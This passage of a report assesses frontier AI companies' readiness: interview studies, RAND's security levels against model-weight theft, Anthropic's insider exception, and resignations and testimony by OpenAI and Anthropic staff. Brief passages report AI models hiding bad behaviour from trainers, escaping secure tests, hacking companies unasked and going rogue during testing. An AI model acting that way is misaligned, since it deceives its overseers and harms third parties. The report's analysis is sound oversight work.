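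Each interview took place in August or September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Interviewers asked fourteen core questions about how AI might speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and remedies participants saw. They could also follow up on an answer, for example by asking what evidence would change the participant's mind. Participants were anonymous and could review their quotations before publication.

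None of the core questions was about whether the participant's employer was ready. The closest was whether colleagues and other teams talked regularly about automated AI research, and whether they were worried or excited.

### How the team classified the answers

Severin Field read the interview transcripts, tagged recurring ideas and grouped them into themes. The team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify participants' positions on questions such as how serious the risk was and whether companies would release their research models. It gave Claude each anonymised transcript in a separate session. In its published example prompt, the team told Claude to find the relevant passages, copy out quotations, choose a category (including "no clear position") and state how explicit the evidence was.

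A researcher can check the quotations, and separate sessions stop one interview from affecting how Claude reads the next. But Field developed the themes alone, and the team did not calculate how often a second person would have agreed.

The example prompt also included the type of organisation the participant worked for. This could matter a lot, since one of the study's main findings is a difference between company and academic researchers. Any assumptions about company staff's views might have biased how Claude interpreted their ambiguous answers. Hiding the affiliation would have been easy and would have removed the problem. Claude's maker was also one of the companies under study, but this is probably less important.

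### Automated research and company oversight

Twenty of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They mostly thought it would make other risks worse. Eighteen transcripts contain some version of this argument, and 17 contain the fear that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. The figure of 20 should be treated with some caution, because the team had largely recruited people for their interest in this subject and then spent most of an hour discussing it with them.

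Commercial pressure to use such systems too quickly, at the expense of safety, came up as a concern in only three transcripts, whereas competition and managers' incentives are central to Gladstone's account. The difference may reflect who took part and what the interviewers asked, since Gladstone gave worried employees a chance to complain about their companies, while Field and colleagues asked researchers about a technology.

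Field and colleagues report in their abstract that 17 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the strongest coding and research models for internal use. The figure in their results section is lower. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the others thought it would depend on things like the company or government policy. Field and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the higher figure may include people who expected companies to sell weaker versions while keeping the best for themselves.

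In twelve transcripts, participants mention keeping an advantage over competitors as a reason to withhold models, and in ten they mention scarce computing power. One former company researcher thought that $100,000 of computing might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make it wasteful to use it to serve customers. Security or the danger of abilities spreading comes up in only six transcripts. In ten, participants mention the need for revenue and investment as a reason to release models.

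A company that keeps a model internal to stay ahead may have done nothing to make it safer. Participants who expected internal deployment were more likely to worry about oversight and the lack of outside scrutiny. A nonprofit researcher called internal deployment a big risk factor because outsiders would have less information.

Company researchers were often positive about the discussions inside their companies. All those at frontier companies said they regularly talked about AI improving itself and that their company encouraged this. One was impressed that leaders raised worries about it themselves and spoke openly about them. This is evidence against the idea that executives ignore the issue or silence anyone who mentions it. But leaders can discuss a risk frankly and still give the safety team too little time. The interviews contain almost nothing about staffing, deadlines or security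 at particular companies.

Participants disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A nonprofit forecaster said that defining a limit more exactly makes it match the danger less closely. Company safety frameworks have the same difficulty. A test score is easy to measure but may miss the danger, and a doubling in the speed of AI progress, which is closer to the real worry, is much harder to establish.

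One company researcher thought checking whether companies obeyed such limits would be "a nightmare", and another thought limits set now would look silly later. A former company researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured measures to increase transparency. The most common suggestions were mandatory reports on progress in automating research and more information about internal models.

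### Company and academic researchers

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path from current systems to automated AI research. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would require major breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected gradual, observable change.

One explanation, from a former company researcher, was that people inside the companies had watched progress overturn one sceptical argument after another. They do have an advantage, since they see new models first. But some participants said that firm believers tend to leave universities for frontier companies, and sceptics pointed out that companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their models can do.

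A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot". Academics' doubt may therefore partly reflect what is safe to say at a university. Self-selection may also explain some of the confidence among company staff.

If the company researchers' forecasts are right, their employers have less time to prepare than most academics assume. Neither group's forecasts show how well the companies are using that time.

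### What interviews add to surveys

Interviewers can ask about reasons that a survey might miss. For example, two people may both expect companies to keep their best models internal, but one thinks the motive will be safety and the other thinks it will be profit. Interviewers can also find out whether someone saw an event, heard about it from a colleague or is giving a general impression. Gladstone's published excerpts rarely include that much detail.

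Neither study can show what share of a company's workforce holds a view. The seven current company researchers in Field and colleagues' study were not a random sample, and they came from an unstated mix of companies. Even if they had been a random sample and had all agreed on something, the true share among their colleagues could be as low as about 65%, because at that share all seven would agree roughly one time in twenty. Gladstone talked to 200 people but provides no count of employees or common set of answers to compare.

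Neither study identifies any participant as security staff at a frontier company. The security official who was unworried about Chinese theft appears only in someone else's account.

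## What security specialists say about the theft of models

RAND (2024) did interview security staff at frontier AI companies, for the study that introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale. Of its 32 experts, eight were senior security staff at these companies, six were other senior staff, and four had worked at one before becoming independent. The others were six government specialists in information security, six prominent people from the security industry, and two experts on insider threats, the risk that someone with legitimate access will steal or sabotage something. (The study's conclusion puts the total at 31.)

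The scale makes concerns about theft easier to check than most other concerns. Someone who says "a criminal gang could copy the weights" is claiming that the company falls short of SL3, and the company can hire testers to find out whether that is true.

RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights and asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for the five types of attacker in the scale. Experts also commented on draft results and discussed them in workshops, though most commented on only a minority of the attacks. The researchers set aside opinions that known cases contradicted and published scores roughly in the middle of the remaining opinions. The published scores combine the views of company staff and outsiders, so they don't show whether staff who defend the companies are more worried than outsiders.

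RAND listed urgent measures that frontier companies had not fully implemented by mid-2024, though it did not rate individual companies. These included keeping every copy of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, setting up insider threat programmes, and paying outside teams to imitate real attackers. RAND thought companies could do most of this within about a year if they made it a priority.

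### Whether anyone could stop the most capable states

The experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require, and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed much more deeply about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation.

There are good reasons for pessimism. Leading states probably know of software flaws that nobody else has found. They reuse their tools, so attacking one more target takes little extra effort. Their intrusions often go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew about had never become public. Company security teams learn mostly from detected attacks, which may be why some specialists think certain methods are impossible when others have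 seen them used.

Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. Even a company at SL4 would stop only most of a leading state's standard operations, and such a state can run more than 100 a year. If a company has a 95% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" but might become so. It thought some of the measures SL5 requires could take around five years to develop, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies. It avoided recommending anything that depended on new scientific discoveries. The strongest pessimists may still be right, but their view is hard to test because much of their evidence is secret. A defence that a stronger state could eventually beat may still keep out criminals and weaker states.

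### Where the companies stand

Thiergart gave the clearest estimate in May 2025, saying that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. Thiergart thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, while some companies were much further behind. Thiergart knew many of the people involved through the industry task force, which then had about 40 members, but stressed that the estimate was personal and that the companies had not published their levels.

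*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, rates frontier companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It relies mainly on published documents and reported incidents, so it is easier to check than Thiergart's estimate but probably draws on less inside knowledge. If both estimates are right, the typical company improved by less than one level in about a year.

The essay is particularly critical of Anthropic, which had several lapses in spring 2026. The company accidentally exposed source code for its programming tool, and unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview, a model it was releasing only to selected organisations. These lapses are reasons to doubt the company's general security. But the essay doesn't report that anyone copied a model's weights, which is different from using a model without permission.

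Anthropic has published more about its security than most AI companies. The essay notes that the notable security controls in the company's February 2026 risk report include letting computers run only approved software, a measure on RAND's SL4 list. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit through the network, while SL4 requires hardware. Having a few SL4 measures doesn't put a company at SL4, because each level includes everything below it and an attacker needs only one gap.

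The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) has passages removed, partly to avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the complete version, so they can judge much better than outsiders whether the company's security plans are adequate. In its policy, Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress openly.

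Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended protections from about SL2 to about SL4 on RAND's scale, depending on what a model could do. These were targets, and DeepMind did not say which level it had reached. No frontier company appears to have published an overall rating of itself on the scale. Publishing one would tell attackers how capable they need to be, but a company could let an independent auditor confirm its rating privately.

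### Why the SL5 standard aims at 2028 or 2029

Thiergart's task force has since drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The attacker could spend years on an operation.

The draft, dated March 2026, aims to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029. A company wouldn't necessarily operate at that level all the time, but it should be able to do so within six months of deciding to. Getting to that point takes years because some of the work is slow even with plenty of money:

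- Companies need specially built sites with controlled entrances and shielding against electronic eavesdropping. They can't quickly add all this to an ordinary data centre.
- Chip makers plan security features years ahead, and a customer who asks after the design is settled is too late.
- Companies have to develop ways of vetting and monitoring staff that come as close as possible to government security clearance.

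The first version of the standard concentrates on these slow jobs so that companies can start on them early.

Even this schedule may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues think companies will need SL5 most when they are close to fully automating AI research. They note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own. On those forecasts, companies could still lack SL5 when their models become worth any effort to steal. In May 2025 Thiergart said the work needed to happen within one or two years and was already about three years late.

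The task force now has about 100 people on its technical side, including security engineers from frontier companies. It thanks Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, and Vijay Bolina, who used to run security at Google DeepMind, among others. The draft says that contributors don't necessarily endorse it. RAND also thanked Clinton and Bolina in its 2024 study, so the study and the standard partly reflect the same people's views.

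Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government involvement, or whether anyone can protect long-distance links between data centres from a leading state. If those links can't be protected, companies might have to carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

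### Gladstone's claim that every company is penetrated

In the strongest public claim about theft, Harris and Harris (2025) write in the summary of *America's Superintelligence Project* that all American frontier AI companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has infiltrated them. The brothers, who run Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how the US government might back and protect a project to build AI far more capable than people. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at leading AI companies, former intelligence officers, former special forces operators and data centre builders.

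The source for this appears much later in the report. A former defence official with long experience of counterintelligence told the brothers he thought all the companies were almost certainly severely penetrated. He may well have had good reasons, but the published text doesn't give them or explain what "penetrated" means. The word could cover both an informant in a company's sales team and a spy copying its best model, though the second would be far more serious.

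Harris and Harris go further and recommend assuming that the Chinese government knows every research secret the American companies have. They call this their own assessment. It may be sensible for someone designing a secure project to assume this, because underestimating a spy could do serious damage. But a sensible planning assumption can easily be false, so this one is little evidence of what has been stolen.

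A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone about two serious weaknesses that, together, would have let someone reach and copy the company's most valuable model. The researcher said that colleagues had reported the problems to security teams and managers, who left them unfixed for months. The researcher did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed them. Because the claim concerns particular flaws, OpenAI could check it against its own records. William Saunders, also a former OpenAI researcher, had given the US Senate similar testimony about access controls in 2024. Gladstone's source is anonymous, so the two accounts may not be independent.

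Several researchers also said security had improved somewhat over the past year but would still fail against a state. That broadly fits Thiergart's estimate a month later. A security expert who often works with the companies told the brothers that reaching SL4 would take at least another 18 months to two years and a massive investment. A former Israeli intelligence operative said that even people who knew cybersecurity and had read RAND's study underestimated how hard SL5 would be to reach.

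Another former OpenAI researcher thought the company's leaders knew they were vulnerable to theft and didn't care, because falling behind would hurt them more. Harris and Harris report this in a footnote, along with the researcher's warning that it was a guess, made without direct knowledge of the leaders' thinking.

They describe their own earlier work less carefully. In the 2024 report they wrote that thieves *might* already have taken American companies' intellectual property. In 2025 they write that insiders they spoke to for that report said states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. They support this with public cases such as a phishing campaign against OpenAI staff, the theft of a Microsoft encryption key, and a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets. These cases show that spies and dishonest employees target technology companies, sometimes successfully, but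 none involved a state stealing a frontier model's weights.

The brothers removed many passages from the public version, and these may contain better evidence. The evidence now public gives readers good reason to believe that several insiders thought their companies could not keep out a capable state, but much weaker reason to believe that China has infiltrated every one of them.

Security probably varies a lot between AI companies. In 2024 Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that it was "far lower" at smaller AI companies than at giants such as Google and Microsoft. The newspaper also reported that Google DeepMind had told members of Congress it was reconsidering how it published research because of how China might use the research.

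### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo in 2023 criticising the company's security. He thought OpenAI was badly unprepared to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights or research secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had first shown the memo to colleagues and a few leaders, then sent it to board members after a serious security incident. The company then gave him a formal warning. He said that when it later dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason. The alleged leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comments.

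OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. It also disagreed with how he had described its security.

Both sides accept that he raised security concerns, and he acknowledges that OpenAI accused him of leaking. They disagree about whether the memo contributed to his dismissal. Companies have a legitimate interest in stopping staff from sharing internal documents, but an employer annoyed by a memo might also be stricter about a minor breach. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here without the company's internal records. The reason for his dismissal also doesn't show whether the memo was right about security.

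After leaving, Aschenbrenner argued publicly that AI companies protected their secrets about as well as ordinary start-ups. Thousands of people could see the most important secrets, he wrote, and there were hardly any background checks. For the time being, he worried more about the theft of research methods than of weights, because a stolen model soon becomes outdated, while a stolen method could help a rival build many later models. RAND's levels for weights would leave much of this problem unaddressed.

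### What isolation costs researchers

Strict security costs money and slows research, and the slowdown may be why even the richest AI companies don't have it yet. RAND found that the most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those likely to do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a company could not be secure unless it cut the number to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND suggested a partial solution, in which researchers use a model through software that lets them run experiments but not copy it.

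The experts also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This approach relies on the large size of frontier models. Copying a two-terabyte model at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Some experts thought companies could impose such limits with little disruption to normal work, while others thought the limits were ineffective and would seriously interfere with legitimate use.

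The draft SL5 standard would require any code to be tested and formally approved before it runs on systems with direct access to the model weights, and the network would have no connection to the internet. A researcher who can now try an idea in an afternoon might have to wait for several other people. These restrictions could be especially bad for safety research, because much of it involves testing the most capable model available in unusual ways.

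Thiergart thinks AI companies can't simply copy government practice. Keeping teams as separate as secret government programmes do would slow them down too much, and official clearance takes too long. Many of the best technical staff aren't US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a data centre in the desert. Harris and Harris, however, suspect that many top researchers would put up with remote sites and close surveillance because they see the work as a calling.

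Competition makes security harder to improve. Aschenbrenner argued that a security measure that slowed research by 10% might be bad for a company that adopted it alone but good for the country if every company adopted it. When security staff say that their employer isn't ready for a state attack, they may therefore be describing a risk that its leaders understand and have decided to accept. In that case, more expertise wouldn't solve the problem, but a rule that applied to every company might.

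*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies ask a wide range of staff what they would want from a more secure workplace and how stricter rules would affect their work. This would help companies learn which restrictions researchers could tolerate and which they would probably try to get around.

### The insider exception

In May 2025 Anthropic had to decide how much protection it could promise against its own employees stealing model weights. Its policy then required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that might significantly help novices make weapons capable of mass casualties. The security half of ASL-3 was meant to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. The attackers it covered, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, included criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted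 methods.

The policy already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a state. On May 14, Anthropic widened this exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. It called the change a minor revision. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic argued that theft was not an important part of the two risks ASL-3 was meant to address. The first was that amateurs would use a model to help make a weapon. An amateur is presumably much more likely to misuse the public product than to recruit a senior engineer to steal the weights. The second was that a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, and Anthropic thought the danger from this didn't depend on theft.

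Critics replied that someone might steal a model for its commercial value, and that it could then spread to people who wanted a weapon. A model that can do a junior researcher's work would also be very useful to a less careful rival.

They also worried about how many people the exception covered. Anthropic did not say what share of its staff had this kind of access, and if most researchers did, the exception was large. It was also unclear whether "insiders" meant only Anthropic's own people or included staff at the companies that run its data centres. Outsiders could get the same access as an employee by taking over that employee's account. RAND similarly says that protecting against insiders at SL3 also helps against attackers who pose as them.

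Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is not the same as RAND's SL3, which covers disgruntled employees. A company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, so rating Anthropic at SL3 requires checking its actual controls as well as its promises.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists some protections against theft by employees: approval by two people for sensitive actions, restrictions on the software that staff can run, and limits on outgoing data. Because of the exception, Anthropic no longer promised that these would stop a well-placed employee, though they might still stop many.

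Anthropic lowered its security standard shortly before a release, and the timing looked bad. The company may have found that it could not meet the old standard in time, or it may have been able to meet it for a while, but only with temporary measures too disruptive to keep. Nothing it has published settles which explanation is right. Even some critics thought the lower standard was defensible for the weapons threshold, and they gave Anthropic credit for publishing its changes when other companies' commitments were weaker or vaguer. They objected mainly to the company changing the standard just before it had to meet it.

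The exception also made it harder for staff to judge their employer. A technical employee can estimate a company's security by asking whether they could steal the weights themselves. An employee who thought they could would often have had grounds under the old wording to say that Anthropic was breaking its own policy, but the same weakness might not have been a breach under the new wording.

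## Resignations, testimony and statements by named staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of several people who left OpenAI in spring 2024 with doubts about its preparations, was mostly worried about theft. Those who left the alignment and policy teams around the same time were more worried about how safety work fared when it competed with new products.

### OpenAI in spring and summer 2024

Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led the company's Superalignment team, which had less than four years to work out how to make AI safe when it is far more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. In a parting post, reprinted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

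Leike knew better than almost anyone whether his team got what it needed, and Fortune later reported that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised. But his post is hard to check because it describes a trend over several years rather than a particular release or decision. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, but he conceded nothing about its priorities. Leike soon joined Anthropic to do similar research, so he evidently still thought a frontier company could be a good place for it.

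Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, had left OpenAI a month earlier. "The world isn't ready, and we aren't ready," he wrote in an email to colleagues, which The New York Times quoted that June. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. This was a prediction, though a governance researcher can base one on how executives have handled smaller decisions. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk. Kokotajlo could speak openly because he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

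By August, only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI were still there, according to Fortune (2024). Obsolete later described this as a loss of more than half, though it is slightly less. Kokotajlo told Fortune that nobody had coordinated the departures and that people were "sort of individually giving up", but he could only guess at some of his colleagues' reasons.

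Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who also left in May, wrote that technology companies can weaken their critics by sowing division among them. Fortune (2024) took this as a comment on OpenAI, although Krueger had phrased it as a point about the industry. She also made clear that many people at OpenAI were still working on policy and ethics, including on its Preparedness Framework. And most of the company's employees seemed content that June, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

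### The Senate hearing of September 2024

On September 17, 2024, four witnesses testified under oath before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. They were William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta on election interference and responsible AI.

Saunders spent three years on the alignment team that became Superalignment, and resigned in February 2024, according to the chair's introduction in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024). Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, criticised OpenAI on all four parts of readiness:

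- **Know-how:** Nobody knows how to keep AGI safe and under control. Trainers reward a model when it appears to do the right thing, and they will need new methods for models that can manipulate them or hide bad behaviour until release.
- **People and time:** The Superalignment team had to work out its methods as it went along. Its leaders and many key researchers left after struggling to get resources.
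- **Rules under pressure:** OpenAI pioneered some of the testing for dangerous abilities, but repeatedly put release ahead of rigour.
- **Theft:** For long periods, Saunders or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4.

The claim about theft is the most specific, because Saunders was describing access he had himself. He didn't claim that anyone had taken a model. His complaint about rushed releases is vaguer, since he doesn't identify the releases in his written testimony.

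Saunders thought someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years, and wrote that he and other employees who had resigned "doubt they will be ready in time". He predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving. He also said he wanted regulation because the incentive to put speed first affected the whole industry.

Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, drew on her two and a half years on OpenAI's nonprofit board. She was never on the staff. Directors see how executives respond to challenges, but they see little of the daily technical work and depend on those executives for much of their information.

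Toner told the senators that the science of measuring AI's risks was extremely immature. She called existing safety methods "bandaids" that probably wouldn't hold as systems got smarter. She said that even a company trying hard to do the right thing had no clear way to know how much testing was enough. Some companies, which she didn't name, therefore did only as much safety work as they could fit in before the launch date, when she thought they should have waited to launch until they met a safety standard.

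Toner was more direct about OpenAI, but gave no details. She said her time on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She was on the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, and she left after he returned. She therefore has unusual knowledge of how the company's oversight worked in a crisis, but may also have reason to judge its leaders harshly.

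Saunders's account of the security flaws is more credible as testimony than it would be as a post on X, because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime and he would know whether the account was true. Testifying under oath adds much less credibility to his doubt that OpenAI will be ready, since an honest witness can easily be wrong about the future. The setting was also friendly, since the subcommittee's leaders had already drafted a framework for regulating AI and nobody on the panel represented OpenAI.

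### What Miles Brundage meant by "ready"

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. As Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness, he had advised executives and the board on how well prepared the company was. Teams he led had also started OpenAI's external red teaming programme and produced its first several system cards.

Brundage wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. He used "ready" to mean able to develop, release and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He disliked that "AGI" suggests a single line that AI will one day cross, and his team had been working on a scale of levels instead.

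He was therefore talking about systems that nobody had built yet, so a company might handle its current chatbot well and still be unready in this sense. His standard was also broader than the one most safety staff use, because it included whether the technology would benefit people and whether governments could regulate the companies.

Brundage added that being ready is different from being on track to be ready in time. He didn't say whether OpenAI was on track, which he thought depended on how its safety culture developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, how AI's abilities progressed and how hard safety turned out to be. But he thought the remaining gaps were big enough to keep him working on AI policy for the rest of his career.

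He also doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find his statement controversial. If he was right, he was describing what senior people at the company already accepted. That makes his statement more credible, but less damning than it sounds when people quote it alone.

Brundage had two main reasons for not singling out OpenAI, and both would still apply if it replaced all its executives. First, a company that takes a risk keeps much of the profit if things go well, while everyone shares the harm if they don't. Commercial incentives encourage some safety work, but he thought it would be irresponsible to rely on them to prevent unfamiliar or unlikely disasters. Second, companies can't easily prove to one another that they are being careful, so each assumes its rivals will cut corners and is tempted to do the same.

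Obsolete suggests a less generous reading. Brundage said he had already told executives and the board a fair amount about the gaps, and one commentator inferred that they weren't listening. Obsolete adds that someone in his position might criticise OpenAI gently to avoid scaring off the careful people it needed to hire. This is possible, but the evidence is indirect. Brundage himself said he left because he wanted to publish more freely, be less biased, and work on problems that affected the whole industry.

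OpenAI offered to support his research after he left. It also dissolved the AGI Readiness team, moving its economists under the company's chief economist and the rest of its members to other teams.

In January 2025, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, announced on X that he had left in late 2024. He wrote that no lab had a solution to alignment and that racing made it less likely that anyone would find one in time. Like Brundage, he criticised the whole industry, but he was more pessimistic about the timing.

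### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its rival xAI, sued OpenAI, Altman and others in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it.

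In May, Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, to testify. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products. She was also concerned that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' experience of safety. When OpenAI dissolved her team, it let members look for other jobs in the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She thought OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work.

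One big advantage of a trial over a Senate hearing is that the other side's lawyers can question the witness. They asked Campbell whether developing AI required huge amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said the mission didn't necessarily. The questioning tested her opinion of OpenAI's business strategy, but revealed little about whether its models were safe.

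Campbell's reported testimony also appears to misdate the end of the Superalignment team. It puts this in late 2024, but Saunders told the Senate in September 2024 that the team no longer existed. The mistake may be the reporter's, and it hardly affects Campbell's main point.

The jury also saw parts of a recorded deposition by Natasha McCauley, another former director. She said the board had "real doubts" about whether it could trust what Altman was telling it, and was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. If she was right, this was a serious weakness in OpenAI's safety arrangements, because directors can't oversee decisions about dangerous models if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them. However, McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman, and she was describing events from 2023 or earlier.

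Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert paid by Musk's side, to assume that a chief executive had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer said a board should not tolerate that. He didn't claim to know whether it had happened, so his testimony isn't evidence that it did.

### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

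Most public criticism by departing staff had been about OpenAI before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic around September 8, 2026. Coxon wasn't on the safety staff. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He could therefore compare the two companies from the inside, but his job wouldn't necessarily have shown him how well either one tested its models or guarded their weights.

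"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Within days, the chief executives of frontier AI companies called for a slowdown, which drew still more attention to the risks (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among them, and Altman quickly agreed. They accepted part of Coxon's complaint, that the industry was moving too fast, though the timing doesn't prove that they were responding to him.

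Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science work at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to develop one.

The second statement is much more informative about readiness than the first, and the head of alignment science should know whether such a plan exists. It also addresses whether companies are on track, which Brundage left open when he said they weren't ready. Hubinger couldn't say clearly that Anthropic was on track.

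Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". As evidence, he cited models from several developers that had broken out of secure tests and hacked real companies without being asked. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. This is his impression, not a survey result, but it would be important if true because senior staff see more of the company.

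Marks stressed that he was not speaking for Anthropic. Staff opinions are easily mistaken for company statements. An AI-generated summary accompanying The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) states that Anthropic admits it lacks a clear plan to control superintelligent AI, which is probably a garbled version of Hubinger's post. A senior researcher's frank opinion is good evidence about the state of the research, but it doesn't commit the company to anything.

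### Video statements from DeepMind and OpenAI staff

Later that month Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, released video statements by current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, said the companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

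Nanda's figure is close to Hubinger's, so this level of concern isn't limited to one company. But, like the survey estimates of extinction risk, it doesn't measure how prepared his own employer is. Ceron Uribe's remark is closer to a claim about readiness, though it covers all the frontier companies and gives no example from OpenAI.

Some participants said that AI companies celebrated the people who built new models more than the people who urged caution. Campbell, who also took part, said that OpenAI had become more siloed before she left and that its direction had become harder to influence. She thought constant reorganisation at some companies made the problem worse. Companies could check this by asking their safety staff how often they have changed managers or lost projects.

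In Palisade's videos, some current staff voice these views under their own names. Palisade campaigns on AI risk and chose whom to film, so the videos can't show how common the views are.

### David Robinson and OpenAI's "trial and error"

David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, had led transparency work on its safety team and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

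Instead, he blamed OpenAI's culture. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company had thrived by releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures get bigger as the models become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). His examples included OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026).

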